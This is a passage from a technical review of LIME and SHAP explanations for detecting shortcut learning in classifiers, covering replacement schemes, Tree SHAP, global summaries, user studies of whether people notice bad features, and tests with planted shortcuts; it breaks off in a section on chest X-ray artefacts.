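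Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version suits a different purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they changed each applicant's highest-scoring features to average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they had scored the features with independent replacement, so that version is more useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. Conditional replacement spreads its scores over related features, which can include some that the model doesn't use, and changing those has no effect on the prediction.

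A second experiment was designed to discover which genes determine a response to drugs. It used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated response that depended on 40 of them. The model was sparse, so it tended to pick one gene from a related set and drop the rest. Conditional replacement recovered more of the 40 because it also gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. A less sparse model combined with independent replacement did about as well, and took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes a similar distinction, with independent replacement for explaining a model and conditional replacement for explaining the wider system that produces the data.

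Independent replacement is better suited to an audit for shortcuts, because the audit is about the model. Conditional replacement gives the same explanation to any two models that behave identically on the data, which Frye and colleagues consider an advantage but which is a serious weakness in such an audit. If the tag and the opacity always occurred together, a model that used only the tag and one that used only the opacity would get identical scores, even though the first would fail in a hospital without tags. To tell them apart, the auditor needs images that have one feature without the other. Independent replacement creates many such images, while conditional replacement creates few or none.

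Conditional scores are more useful when developers have removed a sensitive column and an auditor suspects that other columns act as proxies for it. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index, and conditional replacement still gave the index a score because it was correlated with features such as waist circumference. They add that a plain correlation analysis could also find such proxies. An auditor can also compare conditional scores with independent ones. In the pneumonia example, 0.064 of the opacity's conditional score of 0.189 remains under independent replacement, and the other 0.125 comes from its link with the tag.

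Conditional scores are also harder to compute, because they require estimating how the absent features depend on every possible set of known ones. This takes only counting when there are two columns, but needs separate modelling when there are fifty. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that current software gives no confidence intervals with established coverage for conditional importances, so an auditor can't easily tell how much to trust the scores.

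### Faster versions for trees and images

Many classifiers for tabular data add together the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree checks one feature at a time, sending an example left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced Tree SHAP, which uses this structure. Because the trees' outputs are added, Tree SHAP can explain each tree separately and add up the scores.

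When a tree splits on a feature absent from the subset being evaluated, Tree SHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it. It tracks what proportion of the subsets of each size would reach each leaf, so a single pass covers every subset and the result has no sampling error. The number of steps for one prediction grows as T·L·D², for T trees with at most L leaves and a depth of at most D, whereas a direct calculation with M features grows as T·L·M·2ᴹ. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves, a depth of six and 20 features, that is about 2.3 million steps instead of 1.3 trillion.

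It has a different flaw, because the branch shares mix the two kinds of replacement. Suppose a tree reproduces the pneumonia model by splitting on the tag first and the opacity second. If the opacity is missing, the shares come only from images that reached that branch, so they are conditional on the tag. If the tag is missing, the shares come from all images, as in independent replacement. For the image with both features, the tag gets 0.418 and the opacity 0.035. A tree that splits on the opacity first can give exactly the same outputs, but its scores are 0.235 and 0.218. An auditor would conclude that the first tree uses the tag as a shortcut and the second relies about equally on both features, although the two trees are the same classifier. Frye and colleagues noticed this tendency to favour early splits in a random forest.

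Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) say in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that this "path-dependent" version is still the most widely used. Their algorithm, which the XGBoost library has adopted, computes it up to ten times faster on ordinary processors but does not remove the inconsistency.

Lundberg and colleagues also offer a version with explicit reference data, which uses independent replacement and gives both trees the same scores. Its running time grows as T·R·L, where R is the number of references. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) notes that the SHAP package limits this version to 100 references. Newer algorithms make larger sets practical. According to *WOODELF-HD* (2026), the package's running time depends on the number of predictions multiplied by the number of references, while that of the newer algorithms depends on the sum of the two. For 10,000 predictions and 1,000 references,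 the product is ten million and the sum is 11,000.

Images need another approach because they have thousands of pixels and no columns. The SHAP package's partition explainer repeatedly halves the picture into smaller patches. It first divides the credit between the two halves, treating them as players in a game. It then splits each half's credit between its two parts, keeping the other half either entirely visible or entirely hidden. Because it never tries arbitrary mixtures of distant patches, the number of model runs grows only with the square of the number of patches when the splits are even. The resulting scores are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players in fixed groups.

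Users normally limit how many times the model is run, and the program uses those runs on the regions with the largest effects. When it stops dividing a block, it spreads the credit evenly across that block, so a small tag can appear as a large, faint square. It usually hides a region by blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings, not by copying from reference images. Like LIME, it therefore cannot show that the model would have changed its answer if a tag had been present.

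### The global summary

To describe a model's behaviour over many inputs, users compute SHAP values for each of them and average the sizes of the scores for each feature, ignoring the signs. A bar chart then ranks the features by this mean absolute SHAP value. Signed scores would largely cancel, as the results for the pneumonia data with independent replacement show:

| Features in the image | Images | Output | Tag's score | Opacity's score |
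|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag and opacity | 442 | 0.95 | +0.389 | +0.064 |
| Tag only | 58 | 0.80 | +0.376 | −0.074 |
| Opacity only | 58 | 0.15 | −0.399 | +0.051 |
| Neither | 442 | 0.05 | −0.386 | −0.061 |

The means are about 0.39 for the tag and 0.06 for the opacity. An auditor who knows that the tag is a scanner mark would see that the model relies mainly on it. Conditional replacement would give means of 0.30 and 0.19, a much weaker warning.

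The ratio also depends on the scale of the output, so a bar chart that doesn't state its scale can't be compared with another. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, explain two-class models in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one class divided by that of the other. On that scale, the tag's mean is 3.3 times the opacity's, compared with 6.2 times for probabilities. For yes-or-no verdicts, the opacity's mean is zero.

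A mean also hides how a feature's effect varies. Suppose a second shortcut appears in 1% of images and shifts the output by 0.40 there. Images that contain it get a score of about 0.396 and all the others about −0.004, so its mean absolute value is only about 0.008, lower than that of a feature that scores 0.01 or −0.01 in every image. Lundberg and colleagues designed the beeswarm plot for this problem. Each feature has a row with a dot for each example, positioned by the score and coloured by the feature's value. In their model of mortality among 14,407 people, many medical tests had low means but a long tail of dots to the right, because an extreme result greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. The rare shortcut would appear as a small clump of dots far from the rest. Some auditors also cluster the examples by their scores.

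The dots can spread out even among examples with the same feature value. In the table, a tag gets 0.389 with opacity and 0.376 without it. Lundberg and colleagues found a larger spread for blood pressure, where a reading of 180 raised the predicted risk more in younger people than in older ones. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that a feature's score is unaffected by the other features only if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. In any other model, a high score may partly reflect the values of the other features.

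Neither plot shows where the model is wrong, because ordinary SHAP values explain the model's output without using the label. For example, nine of the 58 patients with opacity but no tag are ill, and the model misses all nine. Their scores are identical to those of the 49 healthy patients in the same row. SHAP can also be applied to the model's error.

A very short bar does not prove that a feature is irrelevant, either. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function of two features whose data all lie on a ring. The output depends on the first feature, yet with independent replacement that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, because the function's values away from the ring, where there are no data, cancel out the feature's effects on it. The case is artificial, and they do not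 claim that ordinary training produces such functions. Their remedy, which is easy to apply, is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the explained examples include the unusual combinations. They prove that a mean of zero on the shuffled data shows that the model ignores the feature, and that a small mean limits how much the feature can matter on those data. In the pneumonia data, shuffling would raise the share of images with only one of the two features from 12% to about 50%.

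## Can people tell from an explanation that a classifier uses the wrong features?

A LIME heatmap or SHAP chart exposes a shortcut only if the person looking at it notices that something is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people do notice in 2016, and their husky and wolf example became a standard argument for using explanations. Later researchers added control groups, which those experiments lacked, and got more mixed results.

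### Huskies, wolves and newsgroups

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

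Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning participated. They first saw ten predictions without explanations, eight of which were correct. The two mistakes were a husky on snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. Then they saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

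| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row is good evidence that LIME can make a visible shortcut obvious. The fall in trust is harder to interpret, because the students never saw a sound classifier. Heatmaps of ragged image patches might make people suspicious of any model. Being asked the same question twice might also make them suspicious, and no group looked at the photographs a second time without heatmaps to test this. The task was also fairly easy, because both mistakes fitted the snow rule and 12 students had thought of it without help.

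A second set of experiments used a flaw that nobody had planted. The 20 Newsgroups collection contains messages from internet discussion groups, and a classifier trained to tell its atheism messages from its Christianity messages was right on 94.0% of test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" is part of a message header. It appears in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are from the atheism class. The test messages have the same headers, so the test accuracy did not reveal the flaw. Removing the headers didn't fix it, because the classifier then used the names of frequent posters.

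Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class to measure how much the misleading words harmed the classifier's performance. They also trained a second classifier after removing many of those words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion, but no expertise in machine learning, usually chose the cleaned classifier over the original when asked which would do better in the real world. They saw both classifiers' explanations of six documents, with up to six words in each explanation. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants. Workers chose the cleaned classifier most often when LIME produced the explanations and SP-LIME selected the documents. A developer who went by test accuracy would choose the original,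 which does little better than chance on web pages.

Other workers then repaired the original classifier. Ten people each saw ten explanations, each listing ten words, and marked the words that seemed irrelevant. The researchers retrained a separate classifier for each person, leaving out the words that person had marked. Five new people reviewed each of these ten classifiers, and five more reviewed each of the 50 classifiers that resulted, which produced 250. With SP-LIME, the three rounds removed about 200 words on average and took under 11 minutes of people's time. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know the pages existed.

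This is stronger evidence than the husky test because the web pages provide an independent measure of which classifier was better. But in the first task, people chose between two classifiers, one of them known to be worse. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) distinguishes this design from the husky design, in which people must identify the wrong reasons behind one model's decisions. A worker choosing between two classifiers only needs to see which list of words looks stranger, and would be right half the time by guessing. An auditor usually has one model and must decide whether its features are bad enough to reject it. The repair experiment also had no comparison group that deleted words without seeing explanations. However, Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup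 data and did not notice its serious problems, which suggests that explanations did help.

### The husky test with control groups

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky test with 242 people, each of whom saw one kind of explanation or none. Participants then had to predict the classifier's answers for new photographs, with the explanations hidden, rather than say whether they trusted it. Anyone who had discovered the snow rule would do well. The classifier was wrong on half of the photographs, so being able to tell huskies from wolves was no help. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) argues that this kind of precaution matters because, when a model behaves as people expect, they can predict its answers without understanding it, and researchers may draw the wrong conclusion about which explanations work.

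After three training sessions of five examples each, people without explanations predicted 62.9% of the classifier's answers. Another group saw decoy heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the photograph and had nothing to do with the classifier. They scored 61.4%, so having a heatmap to look at did not help by itself. Three real methods did:

| Heatmap | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
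| None | 62.9% |
| Decoy | 61.4% |
| SmoothGrad (averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) | 78.0% |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time and records the drop in output) | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM (uses gradients at a late layer of the network) | 84.1% |

Three other gradient methods were not reliably better than no explanation. Colin and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, but they did test occlusion, which also works by removing parts of the image. Their results support the 2016 finding that people can discover a visible shortcut from heatmaps. The results do not show whether people would also have suspected a sound classifier, because this experiment did not include one either.

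### Shortcuts that nobody has named

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) compared sound models with models that used a shortcut. The models estimated a child's developmental stage from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray or recognised ten dog breeds. To create the shortcuts, the researchers added a hospital tag or stripes to the training images of one class, or blurred the background of those images.

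They then checked whether each model used the shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many it now assigned to the shortcut's class. A shortcut model had to reassign more than 85% of them, and a sound model fewer than 10%.

The study tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. All score pixels by how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. LIME and SHAP replace whole features instead, so the results apply to them only by analogy.

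Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with an image-similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the ranges across the four methods for hand X-rays:

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-shortcut detection | Shortcut model on images with the shortcut, and an ideal map that marks only the shortcut | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
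| Cause for concern | Shortcut model and sound model, on images without the shortcut | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Shortcut model and sound model, on images with the shortcut | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

An auditor who looks at heatmaps of tagged images has a good chance of seeing the tag marked. Results were similar for stripes, but the heatmaps did not identify the blur, even on blurred images. A blurred background has no outline for a heatmap to mark, and an auditor who saw scattered marks around a hand would have no reason to suspect blur.

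The cause-for-concern measure tests what happens when an auditor has only images without the shortcut. A high score means that the shortcut model's heatmaps look like a sound model's, so the auditor gets no warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail this test, but their results only partly support that. For the tag, guided backpropagation scored 0.75, while the other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which counts as weak similarity on the paper's scale. Those three methods did produce different heatmaps for the two models, but an auditor without a sound model for comparison could not see the difference, and two sound networks trained from different seeds might also differ.

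False alarms are more worrying. The researchers also compared the sound model's heatmaps for the dog photographs with the ideal map that marks only the tag. The scores were 0.73 to 0.81, almost the same as the shortcut model's 0.71 to 0.88. With the plain gradient, the sound model's heatmaps matched the ideal map better than the shortcut model's did, at 0.76 against 0.71. Large empty areas in both the heatmaps and the ideal map may account for some of this similarity. Even so, a heatmap that marks the tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it if models that ignore the tag get similar heatmaps. *Feature salience* (2026), which tested watermarks and changes in image lightness, likewise concludes that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is, not on how informative it is for the task.

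Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept activation and training-point ranking. Concept activation measures how sensitive the prediction of a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as a hospital tag. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur, and it was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for shortcut and sound models were statistically indistinguishable. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most affected a prediction. For a tagged test image, the shortcut model's list contained more tagged images, but also more images from the correct class. More images from the correct class are usually a good sign, so the list could make a bad model look better.

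The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median answers.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
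|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing else | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the shortcut model. Among people without a warning, those with heatmaps or concept scores gave the sound model a 4 and the shortcut model a 3, while those with predictions alone gave both a 4. The explanations raised some doubt, so Adebayo and colleagues are a little too harsh in concluding that none was effective without a warning. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company would be unlikely to cancel a product because of it. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), 54 people played quality testers at a start-up selling animal classifiers and judged five kinds of model from labels and gradient heatmaps.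 According to the 2022 paper, they also had difficulty diagnosing the models' errors.

### Why knowing the suspect changes the task

An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital tag can choose images that have the tag and explain the classifier's output for the class that the tag favours. An auditor with no such suspicion has to come across a tagged image by chance. If 1% of images have the tag, a random sample of ten includes at least one tagged image only 9.6% of the time, and a sample of a hundred does so 63% of the time. The auditor must then recognise the tag as a problem rather than noise. Concept activation depends even more on prior knowledge, because it tests only the concepts that the user supplies.

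This helps explain why the husky test went so well. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the photographs knowing about the snow, which the students did not. Five of the ten showed snow, and the set included one mistake of each kind. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to think those mistakes helped. The researchers gave 46 people with data-science experience LIME or SHAP explanations of a house-price classifier. With either method, people predicted the classifier's answers better when they also saw explanations of misclassified examples and of counterfactual ones (inputs altered to change the prediction). Snow is also easy to recognise and name, unlike a slight blur.

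Attributions are also less necessary when an auditor already suspects a particular shortcut. An auditor who suspects the tag can paste it onto other images and count how many predictions change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues established which models used a shortcut. Attributions would be most useful for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of, but the evidence that they work is weakest for those cases.

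Automated searches may reduce this problem. Adebayo and colleagues tried the first step of one such method, which cuts images into segments and looks for recurring ones. That step isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and did not work for the stripes or the blur. A more recent method, from *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), did better on sound recordings. It looks for sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations and describes them in words. The researchers planted five shortcuts, and the classifiers learned four. The search clearly identified three of those but described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a shortcut. The test was small, but it shows that a search can find a shortcut without being told which one to look for.

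### When odd features are valid and normal ones are not

After noticing a feature, the auditor must also decide whether it is valid. The newsgroup workers deleted words that seemed to have nothing to do with religion, which works as long as those words really are irrelevant.

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied words that can look like the wrong features but are useful to a classifier. In reviews of car products, "fit" predicts a negative review because people mention fit mainly when a part doesn't fit. "Problems" can predict a positive review, as in "no more problems". The researchers trained a classifier on 200,000 Amazon reviews in each of five product categories and took the influential words from its coefficients, not from LIME or SHAP. They kept only words whose removal made the classifier significantly worse, so each word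 helped classify new reviews.

They then showed 300 crowd workers words that looked odd or ambiguous. Without further help, the workers guessed the right sentiment for 50% of the words. They both guessed right and accepted the word as strong evidence for only 25%. Both results are no better than chance. If workers used these judgments to clean a classifier by hand, they would delete valid words along with the bad ones.

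People did much better when they saw how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, along with example reviews or typical phrases. The counts alone led to more correct answers, but participants did not find them more understandable or trustworthy than no help. An odd word in a LIME explanation is therefore a reason to look at the training examples that contain it before concluding that the classifier learned a shortcut.

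The opposite mistake is to accept an invalid feature because it looks normal, and it is harder to notice. The newsgroup classifier, for example, used the names of frequent posters. If one of them had been called Paul or Matthew, his name would have looked like a valid sign of Christianity.

Images have a similar problem, because a heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what about them matters. If a heatmap highlights part of a lung, the classifier could be using an opacity there or a tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. Colin and colleagues asked 241 people to predict how a network would classify kit foxes and red foxes, and none of the six heatmap methods helped. The heatmaps marked similar regions in both species, such as the ears, without showing what about those regions mattered. Across their experiments, heatmaps helped less when the marked regions of the two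 classes were more alike.

People also tend to make up their own reasons why a feature matters. Qu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schuff and colleagues highlighted random words in reviews as if they were important, and participants made up explanations for why those words predicted the sentiment. In a pilot for their LIME and SHAP study, Jalali and colleagues found that people relied on what they thought feature names such as "crime rate" meant instead of on the scores. They solved this for their experiment by renaming the features F1 to F5. An auditor can't do the same, because nobody can judge whether a feature is valid without knowing what it is.

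### Human markings as a yardstick

To avoid recruiting new judges for every test, many researchers compare explanations with regions or words that people have already marked as reasons for the label. For example, a radiologist outlines the opacity, and the score is the share of the heatmap inside the outline. This can give the wrong answer about an explanation method. For the pneumonia classifier, a faithful heatmap would score 0%, and a false one that marks the opacity would score 100%. Colin and colleagues also object that the comparison assumes classifiers use the same features as people, which is often false. They add that, in earlier work, scores on such benchmarks did not predict whether a heatmap helped people make decisions.

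The comparison makes more sense as a test of the classifier, if the explanation method is faithful. A low score then means that the model uses something people did not mark. That could be a shortcut or a legitimate clue, such as the word "fit", which few people would mark as a reason to call a review negative. A high score doesn't guarantee that the model uses sensible features either. An outline around the lung also contains the tube, so a model that relies on the tube can still score well.

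Measuring faithfulness and plausibility separately is safer, as *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) does for text classifiers. On 100 texts, Kernel SHAP was clearly more faithful than a simpler method that removes one word at a time.

Faithfulness scores do not predict whether people will understand an explanation. In Colin and colleagues' husky and leaf-recognition experiments, the heatmaps that helped people least scored among the best on a standard faithfulness test. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) found that, for SHAP, none of the usual technical measures was associated with clearer explanations or more confident users. It also found that users tended to be less confident when an explanation concentrated the credit on a few features.

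### Explanations that raise trust without improving judgement

The husky explanations lowered trust in a bad classifier, but several experiments from 2026 show that explanatory information can also raise it. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, wrote a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. Its accuracy is 93.7%, which is lower than the 94.8% it would score by predicting success for everyone.

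The 83 participants judged eight candidates while seeing the model's predictions. One group saw little more than each candidate's profile and the prediction. A second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third also saw charts of the candidate's grades and other characteristics and short profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it showed how the model worked. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and followed 89.3% of its mistakes, compared with 75.3%. The group with the least information noticed problems with race or gender most often, but only 12 of its 28 members mentioned them, and nobody in any group worked out the whole rule.

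Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature-importance scores, so their result isn't evidence against SHAP. A SHAP chart with independent replacement would have shown non-zero scores only for race and gender, which should have been hard to miss. Conditional replacement would have made the model's choice of features look more sensible.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested SHAP with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 reviews of cases such as card payments and loan applications. Participants always saw the model's risk score, and usually also an explanation from one of eight versions of SHAP. No version made their decisions reliably more accurate, but several made participants more confident. Compared with no explanation, conditional replacement raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. The increase with independent replacement was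 11%, too small to distinguish from no effect. Users' confidence is therefore a poor sign that an explanation has helped them. The study does not show whether participants would have noticed a bad feature, because they were judging cases and not the model.

Some newer systems use language models to turn SHAP scores into prose. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) argues that these summaries lead people to trust a model without helping them make decisions. It also cites a 2021 experiment in which people with LIME or SHAP explanations made less accurate decisions than people with only the raw data. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants earned a bonus for each AI answer they judged correctly, yet those who saw the model's reasoning or its explanation accepted more answers as correct, including wrong ones. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites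 several studies from 2025 and 2026 with similar results. These studies tested language models' explanations of their own answers, not attribution scores, but a written summary of SHAP scores could have the same effect.

One possible reason is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and pay little attention to what it contains. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experimental evidence for this. Expertise may not help much. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, cites a study in which data scientists relied too heavily on tools such as SHAP.

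In some experiments, though, explanations have reduced over-reliance and improved decisions, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes. The difference may depend partly on what the explanations show. The husky and newsgroup explanations pointed to features that were obviously wrong, such as snow or the word "Posting", whereas the charts in the bar-exam study showed grades and other characteristics that people would expect a sensible model to use.

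## Do LIME and SHAP find shortcuts that were planted on purpose?

People can use explanations to judge a classifier only if the explanations correctly identify the features it uses. This is hard to test on ordinary data because nobody knows which features a trained network uses. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut, such as a fake hospital tag, in the training data. They train a classifier, confirm that it uses the shortcut, and check whether LIME or SHAP highlights it. LIME nearly always finds a single planted word, and SHAP does well on small, distinct marks in images. Both do worse when a shortcut is faint, spread out or made of several parts. Few tests measure how often they highlight a feature that the model ignores.

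### Making sure the model uses the shortcut

A model may fail to learn a planted shortcut, or may learn it alongside the real features. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* trained a network to tell birds from dogs on images that showed every bird in front of the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network labelled 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal they had been paired with, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The researchers took this to mean that a correct explanation should mark only the background.

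Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, disagreed. They trained a network on the same data and found that it did well with either the animals or the backgrounds alone. If a network uses both, an explanation that marks both is correct.

Their procedure forces the network to use the shortcut by making everything else useless. Suppose the task is to distinguish two species of bird, and the shortcut is a watermark. The researchers keep each photograph's label with probability r and swap it otherwise, then add the watermark to every picture whose new label is positive. Without the watermark, no network's expected accuracy can exceed r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. When r is 0.5, the new labels are random, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark. A correct explanation then gives nearly all the credit to the area where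 the watermark can appear. This holds even for pictures without a watermark, because a missing watermark means the label is negative.

The drawback is that real shortcuts compete with real features, whereas a network trained on coin flips has only one thing to learn.

### Planted words

In an early test of this kind, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) added ten artificial features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both classes, so it no longer helped predict the class. The researchers then trained pairs of random forests until they found a pair whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%.

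A simulated user had to pick the better forest using only a few explanations. It distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in them, counted how many predictions would change without those features, and chose the forest with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, it chose correctly more often with LIME than with the greedy word-removal procedure. Selecting the examples with SP-LIME instead of at random helped most when the user saw only a few. LIME's explanations therefore included planted features often enough to distinguish a worse model from a better one, but the simulated user recognised artificial features on sight, which an auditor cannot do.

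Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted more complicated rules. They copied some texts, inserted made-up words and let those words alone decide the label. The simplest rule used one word, another counted that word only if a second made-up word was also present, and the last used the order of two words. Filippova and Ebert's (2022) blog post about the study gives the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which gets label 0 because "zeroa" comes first.

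The altered texts made up a sixth of the training data. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained without it were right 50% of the time. The planted words must therefore have decided the answers. The researchers scored each explanation by precision. If the shortcut has two words, precision is the share of the two highest-ranked words that belong to it. These are LIME's scores for BERT, a language model from 2018, with 3,000 altered copies of each text:

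| Texts | One word | Word that needs a second word | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Long film reviews | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Wikipedia comments | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

LIME nearly always found shortcuts that consisted of a single word. For a two-word shortcut, it would have a precision of 0.50 if it always ranked one word at the top and missed the other. A developer who saw explanations with a precision of 0.59 would therefore often see only half the rule. That could matter for the film-review classifiers that Bastings and colleagues cite, which largely ignore the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A highlighted "3" alone would not reveal this.

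The settings also mattered. Increasing the number of altered copies from 100 to 3,000 raised precision from 0.67 to 1.00 for one word in Wikipedia comments and from 0.44 to 0.71 for ordered pairs in long reviews, with most of the gain coming by 1,000 copies. Replacing a word with BERT's marker for unknown words usually worked better than using its marker for hidden words, and deleting words worked worse on average than either.

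A much simpler method, which scores each word by the size of the gradient, reached a precision of at least 0.99 on seven of the nine combinations for BERT. On an LSTM, an older type of network, its precision was about 0.5 on six of the nine, and LIME did better on eight and equalled it on the other, where both scored 1.00. Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP, and both types of network are now old. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) still cites the study as evidence that how well attribution methods work depends on the type of shortcut and the settings.

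### Planted backgrounds and image artefacts

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* compared the heatmaps for the birds and dogs with an ideal map that marks only the background, using the similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. LIME scored 0.59 and Kernel SHAP 0.58. With a second reference map, the scores rose to 0.88 and 0.78, and the researchers concluded that both methods could identify the background. The higher scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers built the second map from each method's own heatmap of the empty background. A high score mainly shows that adding an animal changes the heatmap of the background very little.

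Zhou and colleagues, including LIME's first author, Ribeiro, got less favourable results with their coin-flip labels. They trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar bird species and one of five artefacts: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of random pixels or a watermark. They analysed the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy.

None of the five attribution methods consistently gave nearly all the credit to the artefact. Gradient SHAP came closest. It estimates SHAP values from gradients at points between reference images and the image being explained, instead of hiding patches. On average, it placed 69% of the credit in areas that covered 40% of the image. A random heatmap would place 40% there, so Gradient SHAP was about halfway between random and perfect.

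The researchers also made the task more realistic by letting the birds themselves predict the label to varying degrees, measured by r. Suppose r is 0.8, so the birds alone give at most 80% accuracy. Guessing gives 50% and the watermark alone gives 100%. The watermark adds 50 points if it comes first and at least 20 if it comes after the birds. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, which is at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70% of the credit. In general, the watermark's share should be at least 1.5 − r. Gradient SHAP's scores for watermarks clearly fell as r rose, as they should, but its scores for the other artefacts showed no such trend.

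Zhou and colleagues also found that the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. This is expected of LIME, because it can only hide things that are already in the image. Some gradient methods can detect absence better. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a model that learned to label any image with a white corner square as a car. On images without the square, the Grad-CAM heatmap still peaked in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain gradient heatmap.

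### Three artefacts in chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) ran a test closer to a real audit. They trained a standard image network, ResNet50, to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They planted one of three artefacts modelled on real ones: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the equipment can cause, or a slanting edge that covers the bottom of the picture. The artefact appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training images that showed the disease, and in none of the others. The real signs of disease remained, so the network could use either those or the artefact.

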